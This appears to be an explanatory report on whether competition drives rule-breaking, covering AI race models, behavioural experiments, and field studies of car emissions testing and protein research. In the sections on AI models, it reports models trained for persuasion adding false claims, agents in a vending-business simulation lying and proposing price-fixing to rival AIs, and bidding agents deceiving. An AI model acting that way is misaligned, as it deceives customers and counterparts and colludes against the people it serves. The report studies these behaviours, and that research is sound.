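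There are exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race safer if capability matters much more than shortcuts. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Sharing information can also help when enmity is low and shortcuts matter a lot. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if each also knows the other's. It is lowest, at 50%, if neither team knows even its own capability.

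AI developers may no longer be able to remain ignorant of where they stand in the race. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought ignorance fairly described AI research, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which methods would work. Today, public rankings such as Epoch AI's index show developers roughly where their released models stand, but don't cover what their rivals have yet to release.

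In a newer model, more competitors also increase the danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, considers companies racing to build AGI, meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources stay the same but more companies share them, a larger part goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

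When enough companies are competing, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Companies in this position might welcome a rule that slowed everyone down, and Bueno de Mesquita thinks this could be one reason some AI companies call for regulation.

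Shleifer expects richer competitors to behave better, but in this model the effect of wealth depends on how many companies are racing. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner. When there are few companies, more resources can also make AGI safer, because each company can put more into both speed and safety. When there are so many that AGI is a bad bet for the companies themselves, extra resources make it more dangerous. The model assumes that being first is enormously valuable. Short leads like those in the previous section could make that assumption less plausible, unless reaching AGI first brings a much more lasting advantage.

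### Can a company afford to stop first?

A company that wants to slow down has to worry about what its rivals will do. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study two firms that develop a technology at the same speed. Either firm can stop, but it can't start again. The further the leading firm goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and each keeps earning from what it has built. When the risk is high enough, each firm would rather stop, but only if the other does too.

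If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends before it gets completely out of control, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. The race can still go further than development would without real competition. With one set of the paper's illustrative values, a firm whose rival never got started would stop after about 1.9 units of development. Two evenly matched firms could continue to about 3.5 units, where the risk at any moment is almost twice as high.

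If firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, the first to stop falls behind and still faces the danger until its rival finds out. It can then be an equilibrium for both firms to race forever, although there are also equilibria in which both stop. In another of the paper's examples, the firms can get stuck in an endless race if they take more than 15 units of time, on average, to notice that a rival has stopped. If they discounted future profits twice as heavily, the limit would be 7.5. Fast growth can raise discount rates, as the previous section explained, so companies in a faster-growing industry might need to notice sooner. Greater danger raises the limit, because it makes racing forever less attractive.

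Trust matters even more than speed of detection. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be a type that never stops, rather than a rational one. If a firm is confident enough that its rival is the type that never stops, it has no reason to stop either, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. In their example, disaster is certain if each firm gives its rival less than about a 5% chance of being rational, even when firms notice a stop immediately. That threshold is very low, but the example makes disaster so likely that continuing to race is worth little.

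Faster detection can also make firms less willing to stop. If a firm would learn quickly that its rival had stopped, it may prefer to keep going and wait for proof. At some intermediate levels of trust, faster detection therefore eliminates an equilibrium in which both firms would have stopped at once. A firm benefits from stopping first and relying on its rival to follow only when detection becomes faster still.

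This need not contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, in which the safest teams are the ones that know least. The two models concern different kinds of knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues ask what happens when teams learn how capable their rivals are, which often lets them see when a shortcut would benefit them. Fudenberg and Koh ask what happens when firms learn whether a rival has stopped, which can reassure a firm that wants to stop too. A company could let inspectors confirm that it had stopped training new models without revealing how good its existing ones were.

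Better safety research doesn't necessarily stop firms from racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can choose any speed from a complete pause to an all-out race, while safety research raises the level of technology that is safe at its own pace. If risk grows in proportion to how far the leading firm exceeds that level, racing at full speed remains an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the technology can. Firms that are tied can also pause together while they are only a little past the safe level, but beyond a certain point they race. The firms in this model count only their own losses, and slowing down would be easier if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

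### When rule-breakers grow faster

In all these models, people respond to what their rivals do or might do. But a selection effect can make rule-breaking more common even if every company ignores its rivals and keeps its old habits.

Suppose companies that break a rule produce 5% of an industry's output. They double their output every 10 months, while companies that comply double theirs every 12 months. After ten years, the rule-breakers have doubled their output 12 times and the others 10 times, so the rule-breakers have grown four times as much. Their share of the industry's output has risen to about 17%.

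In a slower industry, rule-breakers might double every 10 years and the others every 12. Rule-breakers still grow 20% faster, but after ten years they have doubled only once, and their share has risen to about 5.6%.

| Rule-breakers' share of output | Doubling in 10 and 12 months | Doubling in 10 and 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 5% |
| After three years | 7.4% | 5.2% |
| After ten years | 17% | 5.6% |
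| Time until they reach half | 21 years | 255 years |

Rule-breakers gain market share sooner in a fast-growing industry, though they gain no more for a given amount of growth. If the fast and slow industries both grew a thousandfold, rule-breakers would end up with the same share in each. The speed matters because courts and legislatures don't work faster when an industry grows faster. If a law took ten years to pass, rule-breakers would still be marginal in the slow industry by then, but they would already have about a sixth of the market in the fast one.

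The example assumes that breaking the rule helps a company grow faster every year, as it might if the rule required a new safety test for every product. If the rule-breakers in the fast industry instead gained six months only once and then grew at the same rate as everyone else, their share would rise only from 5% to about 7% and stay there. The example also leaves out penalties and new competitors, and few industries could keep doubling every year for a decade.

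Selection and imitation can reinforce each other. As rule-breakers supply more of a market, they have more influence over its prices, and by Shleifer's argument the remaining companies then find it harder to afford to follow the rule. Some of them would start breaking it too, so after ten years rule-breakers could produce well over 17% of output.

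## Do people and AI systems behave worse when they compete?

The models in the previous section predict that people will cut corners if they can't otherwise keep up with their rivals. Experimenters can test part of this by randomly assigning people to do the same task with or without a rival. If the competitors behave worse on average, competition is probably the reason. Most of these experiments last only a few minutes, so they provide little evidence about whether rule-breakers keep what they gain.

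### Forty-five tests of the same question

In an influential early experiment, more people gave up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they competed in a market. Later studies with other designs gave mixed results. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) asked teams of researchers to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, to find out how much the results depend on the design. Each experiment had to measure moral behaviour both with and without competition.

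The organisers received 95 designs and chose 50 at random, of which 45 went ahead. A total of 18,123 people completed the experiments in January 2022, about 400 for each design. They were randomly assigned to an experiment and to either compete or not. Each team had registered its main analysis beforehand, so it couldn't change its measure of morality after seeing the results.

The rules in these experiments were moral norms. Twenty-three designs measured cheating or deception, nine measured donations to charity, nine measured generosity to other participants, and four measured something else. In one design, people solved puzzles for five minutes and reported their own scores. Everyone earned 10p for each answer they claimed, and in the competitive version they earned another 70p if they claimed more than a randomly chosen opponent. In another design, people competed in groups of 25 for a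 £10 bonus and then decided how much of a separate 50p to give to charity.

On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse. The effect, measured by Cohen's d, was −0.085 (95% confidence interval −0.147 to −0.022). Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect, and this is less than half that. A randomly chosen competitor would have behaved worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition made no difference.

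Huber and colleagues decided in advance to call a result significant only if its p-value was below 0.005. The main estimate had a p-value of 0.008, so they call it "suggestive". When they analysed all 45 experiments in the same way, the effect was −0.086 and was significant. It shrank to about −0.065 after they allowed for four designs in which the dropout rate differed between the two conditions. The half of the designs that other teams rated most informative showed no clear effect when analysed separately.

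The effect also varied a lot between designs. With the standardised analysis, the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs, about twice the average effect and 57% larger than the typical sampling error. Four designs produced clear evidence that competition made people behave worse, and one produced clear evidence that it made them behave better. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments could easily have been wrong about the average effect.

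Behaving badly could help someone win in 26 of the 45 designs, including the puzzle experiment, but not in the other 19, such as the one with the charity donation. The 26 are the most relevant to a race. If people respond mainly to payoffs, as Becker assumed, competition should worsen behaviour mostly in that group. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups, although they had too few designs to rule one out. Whether bad behaviour could help someone win, the type of moral behaviour and whether winners got money together explained at most 6.4% of the variation between designs.

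### Losing and falling behind

The average effect may be small because competition affects only some competitors. In Medical Xpress' *Does competition make us less moral?*, a member of one of the 45 teams describes an experiment in which pairs competed in a number-guessing game, and then each person separately played a game that measured honesty. Competition had a small overall effect (d = −0.1) that wasn't statistically significant. But the losers became more dishonest (d = −0.34), while the winners didn't change.

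This is four times the average effect in the whole project, but it comes from a single team, which found it while exploring its data after the experiment and described it as "yet to be replicated". When 45 teams look through their data, some will find patterns due to chance. The losers may also have differed from the winners before they played, if the guessing game took any skill. Even if the result is real, these people weren't cheating to catch up, because the game they had lost was already over.

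Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied people who could still catch up. They paired participants and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each further round had a one-in-five chance of ending it. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared the prize.

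Players also earned points in each round. Safe development earned 1 point if the rival chose Safe too, and 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. Unsafe development earned 2.4 points if the rival chose Safe, and 2 if the rival also chose Unsafe. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

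Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average length. If both players always choose Safe, they tie and get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, one Unsafe choice in nine rounds brings only a 10% chance of a setback, so that player can expect about 99 points. But if both always choose Unsafe, they tie again, and each can expect only about 7 points. A player therefore gains by being slightly less careful than a careful rival, but both do much worse if neither is careful.

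Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses in advance, and both failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%. Their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand in a separate task, didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe either. The experimenters added the 10% version later. After the first round, players in the two riskier versions were somewhat less likely to choose Unsafe than those in the 10% version, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

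Fernández Domingos and Han then explored what else might explain the choices, using 2,888 decisions made by 338 participants from the second round onwards. The table gives the main coefficients from two versions of their fullest model. A positive coefficient means the player was more likely to choose Unsafe.

| What happened before the choice | Ignoring the player's first-round choice | Allowing for the player's first-round choice |
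|---|---|---|
| The rival chose Unsafe in the last round | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) |
| Each step the player was ahead, if both had just chosen Safe | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
| Change in the effect of each step ahead if the player had just chosen Unsafe | 0.448 (p = 0.016) | 0.466 (p = 0.011) |

The rival's last choice mattered in every version of the model that included it. If a player had just chosen Safe and was level with the rival, an Unsafe choice by the rival multiplied the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by about 1.8 or 1.9. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

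The evidence on falling behind is weaker, although the paper's title puts it first. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe, but this result is barely significant in one version of the model and not significant in the other. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the coefficients add up to a small opposite effect, in which players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. A player's position also depends entirely on earlier choices. Each Unsafe choice gains half a step, so a player who is one step behind has chosen Unsafe two fewer times than the rival. This makes it hard to tell whether players feared losing or were reacting to how the rival had played.

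People would be expected to copy their rivals in a race to the bottom, but no player here broke a rule, because the experiment allowed unsafe development. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful alone. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting the coefficients as causal effects, because each choice depends on everything both players have done so far.

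### AI models trained to win an audience

Companies and political campaigns already use language models, AI systems that produce text, to write advertisements and speeches. They have an incentive to train them to be more persuasive than their competitors' models. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether this training also makes the models less honest.

El and Zou used two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote competing messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that the majority preferred. In a second training method, the model also learned to predict what the simulated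 people thought of each message. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful.

In the headline results, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. However, only the two engagement figures come from the same model and training method. The two sales figures come from different training methods, and the two election figures come from different models. The gains measure how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model to the untrained one, so a 6.3% increase in sales means that the trained model won 56.3% of the comparisons.

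The table shows each gain beside the change in honesty for the same model, trained with the second method. To detect false claims, El and Zou had another AI model, GPT-4o, compare each message with the original description, biography or article.

| Task | Model | Comparisons won against the untrained model | Messages with false claims before training | Messages with false claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
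| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims increased in five of the six cases, but some of the increases were tiny. The 14% rise in deceptive sales pitches is about one extra pitch in 300. El and Zou ran the check three times, and in two of the runs the trained and untrained Llama models had the same rate. The share of Qwen's social media posts with false claims nearly tripled, and this result hardly varied between runs. In one example, a news report said that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and a trained model wrote that 80 had died. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so winning an audience doesn't always require more false claims.

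The results also depend on how the audience is simulated. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies, training still increased misleading sales claims and populist language. But on average it no longer increased disinformation in campaign statements, and posts that encouraged harmful behaviour became slightly less common.

Human participants favoured the trained Llama model's product description over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 answers, which suggests that the gains aren't limited to simulated customers. But the participants only said which description made them more likely to buy, and none of them had to use a product that didn't match its description. El and Zou acknowledge that real customers might notice and punish false claims.

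A more basic problem is that El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones. A company without rivals could also train a model to please customers, and that model might exaggerate just as much. To isolate the effect of competition, one would have to train a second model on customers' approval of single messages, with no competing message.

Still, the experiment shows how dishonesty could spread without anyone intending it. If exaggerated pitches win slightly more often, training on the winners will produce more of them, even if the model has no information about a rival. This is closer to a selection effect than to an incentive effect, though training selects messages instead of companies. Some of these messages could also break the law, since US law prohibits deceptive sales claims. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention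 the material.

### AI models running rival businesses

More capable models can misbehave in competition without any special training. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulation in which AI models, usually four at a time, run rival vending machine businesses for a year. Each starts with $500, buys its own stock, sets its prices and can email the others. The instructions tell the models to make a profit, but don't encourage or forbid dishonesty.

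Li and colleagues examined 2,583 emails from 20 simulations with 13 models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. They counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. By this measure, 12.6% of the emails were misaligned, and every simulation had some. In one email, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed to Gemini 3 Pro that they both charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Such an agreement between real companies would violate American competition law.

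The models seemed to respond to each other much as the human players did in the race game. If one of the last five emails from another agent had been misaligned, the odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high, which would raise a 12% chance to about 18%. The odds were still 1.42 times as high when Li and colleagues compared each agent only with itself, so the pattern isn't just due to some models being worse than others. But the comparison is observational, so it doesn't prove that misaligned emails caused misaligned replies.

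The idea that struggling businesses cheat more has less support. Agents with low stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending a misaligned email, but the link weakened when other AI models judged the emails. Falling revenue had no detectable effect, although only 196 emails came from agents with enough history to test it. More capable models were no more or less likely to send misaligned emails.

Misaligned emails also became less common over the year, with the odds falling by about 10% every 30 days. Game theory predicts the opposite for a contest with a known end. The agents may have tested each other early on and then settled into routines. Bankruptcies may also have removed some misbehaving agents, but that can't fully explain the decline, because individual agents improved too.

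It isn't clear how much of the misconduct was deliberate. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims, most often that a payment or delivery had already happened. Summaries of the models' reasoning were available for 131 of the emails with false claims, and the main judge found no explicit intention to deceive in any of them. Many of these claims may have been mistakes, although the summaries could have left out some intentions. Explicit intent was more common in proposals to collude. In another 69 emails that looked innocent, the reasoning showed that the agent was knowingly misleading the recipient.

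The simulation also doesn't show that competition caused the dishonesty. The same models earned an average of $3,076 when they ran a business alone and $1,447 when they competed, but Li and colleagues didn't compare the models' honesty in the two settings. A fair comparison would have to give the models running a business alone opportunities to lie, such as in deals with suppliers or customers.

Dishonesty doesn't necessarily help AI models win, either. In the baseline tests in *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents that couldn't learn from earlier rounds bid for contracts. They deceived in more than 84% of cases even when their instructions didn't mention deception. With explicit permission to deceive, their bids became more deceptive but didn't win more often. In bidding over several turns, one group of high-performing models won 80% of the time when the instructions didn't mention deception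 and 66% when they allowed it.

### Small stakes and a fixed speed

The people in these experiments had little to gain. Huber and colleagues paid participants £1.30 for up to 15 minutes, plus an average bonus of at most £1.70. The participants were anonymous and competed with strangers. The prize and the expected penalty in the earlier inequality were both close to zero, which left conscience as the main influence on behaviour. A prize worth millions might tempt many more people. But people may lie about a puzzle score more readily than about a safety test, because a false score hurts hardly anyone. The effect outside the laboratory could therefore be larger or smaller. Field data on firms and scientists involve much higher stakes, but competition in those settings is seldom assigned at random.

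The gap between simulation and reality may be smaller for AI. If people let AI assistants do their shopping, as El and Zou suggest they might, a seller's model would try to persuade another model, much as it did in training.

None of these experiments varied the speed of technological change. In the race game, an Unsafe choice always gained half a step, and any setback came at the end. An experimenter could make progress compound, so that an early lead grew, or delay the setback until the winner had spent part of the prize. If faster change increases the reward for breaking rules, players should choose Unsafe more often in these versions. Another version could introduce a new technology halfway through that erased any lead. If Suarez and Lanzolla are right, players should then have less reason to take risks early on.

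## Do firms and scientists cut corners when rivals are close?

A garage that fails a customer's car at inspection can lose years of repair work, and a scientist who publishes second can lose credit for a long project. Both have much more at stake than people in a short experiment. To show that competition changes their behavior, researchers have to rule out other differences between those with many rivals and those with few.

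### Emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private businesses, mostly repair garages, to test cars' emissions. The state fixes the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing their cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. A garage that loses a customer can lose far more than the test fee, because servicing and repairing a car such as a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee costs more than $2,200 a year.

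Passing a car that should fail is illegal, but not very difficult. The test reads the car's computer, which turns on a warning light and stores a code when it detects a fault. A mechanic can clear both just before the test. Some of the computer's self-checks then remain incomplete until someone has driven the car for a while. The rules allow one or two incomplete checks, so a faulty car can still pass.

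Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They measured competition by counting the other test garages within 0.2 miles of each garage, or about two city blocks. They couldn't observe cheating directly, so they looked for garages that passed more cars than expected, given each car's make, model, age and mileage, as well as the area and year.

On average, 93% of cars passed. Each extra competitor nearby raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, so roughly one in 80 cars that would have failed passed instead. The first competitor had about three times the effect of a typical one, and pass rates kept rising until a garage had five or six competitors nearby.

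The increase in pass rates came entirely from cars that were easier to cheat with. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two incomplete checks, while newer ones could have only one. An extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 points and left that of the newer cars unchanged. Busy areas might also have better mechanics, but better repairs should have raised the pass rates of both groups. Competition also had no clear effect on luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch garages.

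Bennett and colleagues also looked at 442 garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of the New York City police. These garages have no customers to lose, and they passed fewer cars when they had more neighbours. This fits the idea that competition for customers causes the leniency, but it also suggests that crowded areas differ in other ways that affect pass rates.

New garages reacted most strongly to competition. In a garage's first year of testing, each nearby competitor raised the garage's pass rate by about 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 for an established garage. Bennett and colleagues conclude that new garages lead the decline in standards, using leniency to win customers because they can't offer low introductory prices.

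The estimates suggest that new garages were more lenient than established ones only when they had at least five competitors within two blocks, and only about 6% of all garages had that many. With no competitor nearby, new garages passed about one percentage point fewer cars than established ones. Four in ten new garages stopped testing within a year, and another third stopped in the second year.

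The expected penalty was probably low. In 2010, the state revoked the licences of 66 garages and suspended those of 109, out of more than 11,000 garages in the study. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from California, Mexico and New York that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail the test pass fraudulently.

### When a second company arrives

A study from Chile provides stronger evidence that competition causes this kind of cheating. There, the government decides how many companies can test cars in each area and sells the right to do so through public tenders, usually for ten years. The tender fixes the price, and stations can't repair cars or even advertise, so they have few legal ways to compete.

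In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) studied 13 markets outside the capital, Santiago, where the government added a competitor between 2015 and 2024. They used number plates to track cars that were at least ten years old, and compared each car's results at the same station before and after the competitor arrived. Their comparison group was 49 markets where the government hadn't added a competitor. The data covered more than 15 million inspections.

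In Vallenar, a small, isolated town with one station, the pass rate rose sharply when a second opened, and the two then passed a similar share of cars. Across the 13 markets, the pass rate for emissions at existing stations rose from about 90% to 95%, which roughly halved the share of cars that failed. The pass rate for safety checks also rose by about 5 percentage points, and the pass rate for the whole inspection rose by nearly 10.

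Barahona and colleagues also estimated, for cars of different ages, how many percentage points higher the pass rate is than in a market with one company.

| Age of car | Two companies | Three companies | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 years | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 5–10 years | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10–15 years | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 15–20 years | 6.0 | 6.8 | 9.1 |
| Over 20 years | 5.6 | 6.8 | 9.5 |

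Most of the increase comes with the second company. Few new cars fail anyway, so a station gains little by being lenient with them.

Surprisingly, two companies were enough for cheating to occur. They test the same total number of cars whether both are honest or both cheat, and a company that cheats risks losing its concession. They also deal with each other for years, which should help them cooperate. But if only one company is strict, drivers can go to the other. Government agents made unannounced visits to stations every week, but the government ended only three concessions in ten years for issuing certificates without inspecting the cars.

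Barahona and colleagues followed the same stations as their number of rivals changed, which is a big advantage over the New York study. Bennett and colleagues mainly compared garages in different places, which may differ in ways the data don't capture. Because existing stations changed their behaviour, Barahona and colleagues' result is an incentive effect rather than a selection effect. It is probably also a race to the bottom, since each station had a reason to match the other's leniency.

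A company that learns to cheat in one market can go on to cheat in others. Skorin Uranga and Montero Ayala (2024), in *Delegating environmental enforcement to private agents*, found that Chilean testing companies learned to distort their pass rates and took this knowledge into unrelated markets.

The Chilean evidence has weaknesses too. The government added competitors mainly where the number of cars was growing, so the 13 markets weren't chosen at random. Pass rates also began to rise about six months before the new competitor opened. Stations knew about the competitor a year in advance, and Barahona and colleagues think they were already building a reputation for easy passes. But some other change in those markets could also explain the early rise. When the researchers didn't allow for a separate long-term trend at each station, the estimated effect was smaller and less precise.

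A higher pass rate could mean that stations with rivals are cheating, or that stations without rivals are failing cars unfairly. But stations without rivals can't sell repairs, so they would gain little from unfair failures beyond a small fee for a second inspection. Cars that failed at these stations were 10 percentage points more likely to pass the following year, which suggests that their owners had fixed real faults. Inspections took about 25 minutes on average before a competitor arrived, and 26% less time afterward. This could mean better service, less careful checks, or both.

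Air pollution also rose. The concentration of fine particles increased by about 20% where a competitor entered. This seems high for a change in car inspections, since traffic is only one source of these particles. The estimate is based on only seven markets that gained a competitor and is quite uncertain, and the effect fades after two years. Accidents didn't increase, even though more cars passed their safety checks. Drivers may notice and repair faulty brakes for their own safety, but have less reason to fix exhaust problems, which mostly harm other people.

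In the summary of their working paper, *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* (2026), Barahona and colleagues write that giving each market to a single operator "proves effective in reducing approval rates". But they calculated this from markets that gained a competitor and did not observe what happened when a market lost one. They estimate that cars emit 31% more in Santiago, and 19% more elsewhere in Chile, than they would if each market had a single operator. The Santiago figure is less certain because it relies on the effect of competition measured in smaller places.

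### Why the two effects differ so much

The arrival of a competitor raised the pass rate on vehicle emissions tests by 5 percentage points in Chile, but by less than a tenth of a point in New York. Barahona and colleagues argue that most stations are already lenient once drivers have several to choose from, so another station makes little difference. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, where ten companies operate, they found almost no effect there either.

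Nearly half of the garages in New York had no competitor within two blocks, but their customers could easily drive a little further, so these garages weren't isolated like Vallenar's only station. The small effect in New York is therefore compatible with widespread cheating. Competition could also have a large effect on behaviour even if adding competitors to a crowded market does little.

Carmakers may respond to competition in a similar way. Volkswagen fitted cars with devices that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study by Chopra and his co-authors, whose models linked fiercer competition to more cheating. They measured competition partly by how many similar cars a buyer could choose instead, and they used measurements of actual emissions, which are harder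 to fake than laboratory results. In Baumann and Friehe's theory, closer substitutes can increase or reduce crime when the fine is fixed, and this study suggests that the increase was the stronger effect among carmakers.

### Rushing to publish first

The testing stations competed for customers but didn't have to finish anything before a rival. Finishing first matters more in science. Structural biologists, for example, work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape usually gets more credit than the second. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested whether this makes scientists rush.

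Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein shapes, or structures. For each structure, the archive records how closely the model fits the experimental data and how fine a detail the experiment could detect. They could therefore measure how well a team had done its work without relying on citations, which also depend on how important the protein is.

They measured how promising a project looked at the start by predicting its citations from what scientists already knew, such as the protein's type, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared very promising projects (the 90th percentile) with unpromising ones (the 10th percentile).

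About 6% of unpromising projects turned out to be in a race with another team, compared with about 10% of promising ones. Teams usually took about 1.8 years to get from collecting data to depositing the structure for an unpromising project, and about two and a half months less for a promising one. The promising structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen promising structure would be worse than a randomly chosen unpromising one about 69% of the time.

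Allowing for the size and complexity of the protein reduced the quality gap by only about 10%, so the gap is probably not mainly due to promising proteins being harder to study. It was also not mainly due to careless scientists choosing popular topics. Among projects led by the same scientist, the promising ones were still about 0.5 standard deviations worse, although the difference in speed was smaller and no longer statistically significant. This points to an incentive effect, as in Chile.

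Hill and Stein also looked at structural-genomics groups, which receive public money to map a wide range of proteins. These groups had less reason to race, since they published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists. As projects became more promising, the quality of the groups' work fell less steeply than that of other scientists, and the groups spent slightly longer on the promising ones. This suggests that the drop in quality isn't only because promising proteins are harder, since that would have affected the groups just as much. The groups aren't a perfect comparison, because they tended to study smaller, simpler proteins and deposited their results more than a year sooner on average.

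In a survey of scientists from several fields, Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Scientists who thought they faced strong competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. People don't always do what they say in a survey, but this is the only part of the study in which the level of competition was randomly assigned.

Unlike the lenient garages, these scientists broke no law. Publishing a low-quality structure isn't fabrication, and other scientists can see its quality scores in the archive. At most, a team that rushed broke a professional norm of careful work, and even that is debatable because a rough structure published early can be more useful than a better one published later. The study is good evidence that competition makes people less careful, but someone who skips a check might still refuse to invent data.

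Other teams eventually make up for most of the quality lost to less careful work, but they nearly always need a new experiment to do so. Assuming a cost of about $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving structures that racing had made worse. With a wider range of costs per structure, the estimate is $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. Giving the first team more time would have cost less than these repairs. However, the figures leave out the benefit of having the first version sooner because of racing.

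### What scientists lose by coming second

A difference of 4 percentage points in the chance of a race seems too small to explain such a large gap in quality. But Hill and Stein could count only the races that show up in the archive, while scientists respond to any rival they think might exist. Scientists may also fear losing more than they need to.

Hill and Stein's *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025) examines 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which at least two teams deposited the same structure before seeing each other's results. The archive hides a structure until about the time the paper comes out, so most losing teams did not know they were in a race. Since both teams had already finished their work, the later difference between them mostly reflects the value of being first. The winners may have been slightly better scientists, but the outcome was hard to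 predict from the teams' experience or reputation.

The losers' papers received 21% fewer citations and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, but a losing paper still got 44% of the pair's total citations. Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists, who were much too pessimistic about the risk of being scooped, or beaten to publication, after submitting a paper.

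| | What scientists expected | What the archive data show |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

Multiplying the chance of being scooped by the share of citations lost gives an expected loss of about 16% using the scientists' estimates, but only 0.6% using the data. In the earlier inequality, a person's decision depends on the gain they expect, so someone who overestimates the prize for being first may cut corners for very little gain. Better information might reduce the pressure to rush, even if the rewards stayed the same.

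The fear is partly justified. The 3% covers only the final months before publication, and being scooped earlier can be worse because top journals rarely accept a paper if a rival published the same result before it was submitted. After being scooped, scientists also received 20% fewer citations for their later work, and those new to the field received 34% fewer. This could make rushing more tempting for people early in their careers.

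Reputation affected credit more than being first did. When a well-known laboratory beat a little-known one, it received 65% of the two papers' citations. When the little-known laboratory won, it received 46%, so a little-known team that wins by cutting corners still gets less credit than the famous team it beat. Winning added 11 percentage points to either laboratory's share, while being well known added 19.

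### Fraud in booming industries

All of these studies compare people who face more competition with people who face less, but none isolates the effect of the speed of technological change. Car inspection changes slowly, and Hill and Stein compared more and less promising proteins rather than periods of faster and slower progress.

The closest evidence comes from industries that investors expect to grow. *Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions* (Wang, Winton and Yu, 2010) studied American companies that were going public. Companies were more likely to commit fraud when investors were more optimistic about their industry, but less likely when investors were extremely optimistic, possibly because companies could then raise money without lying. The paper attributes this pattern partly to how closely investors monitored companies and how much executives' pay depended on short-term results.

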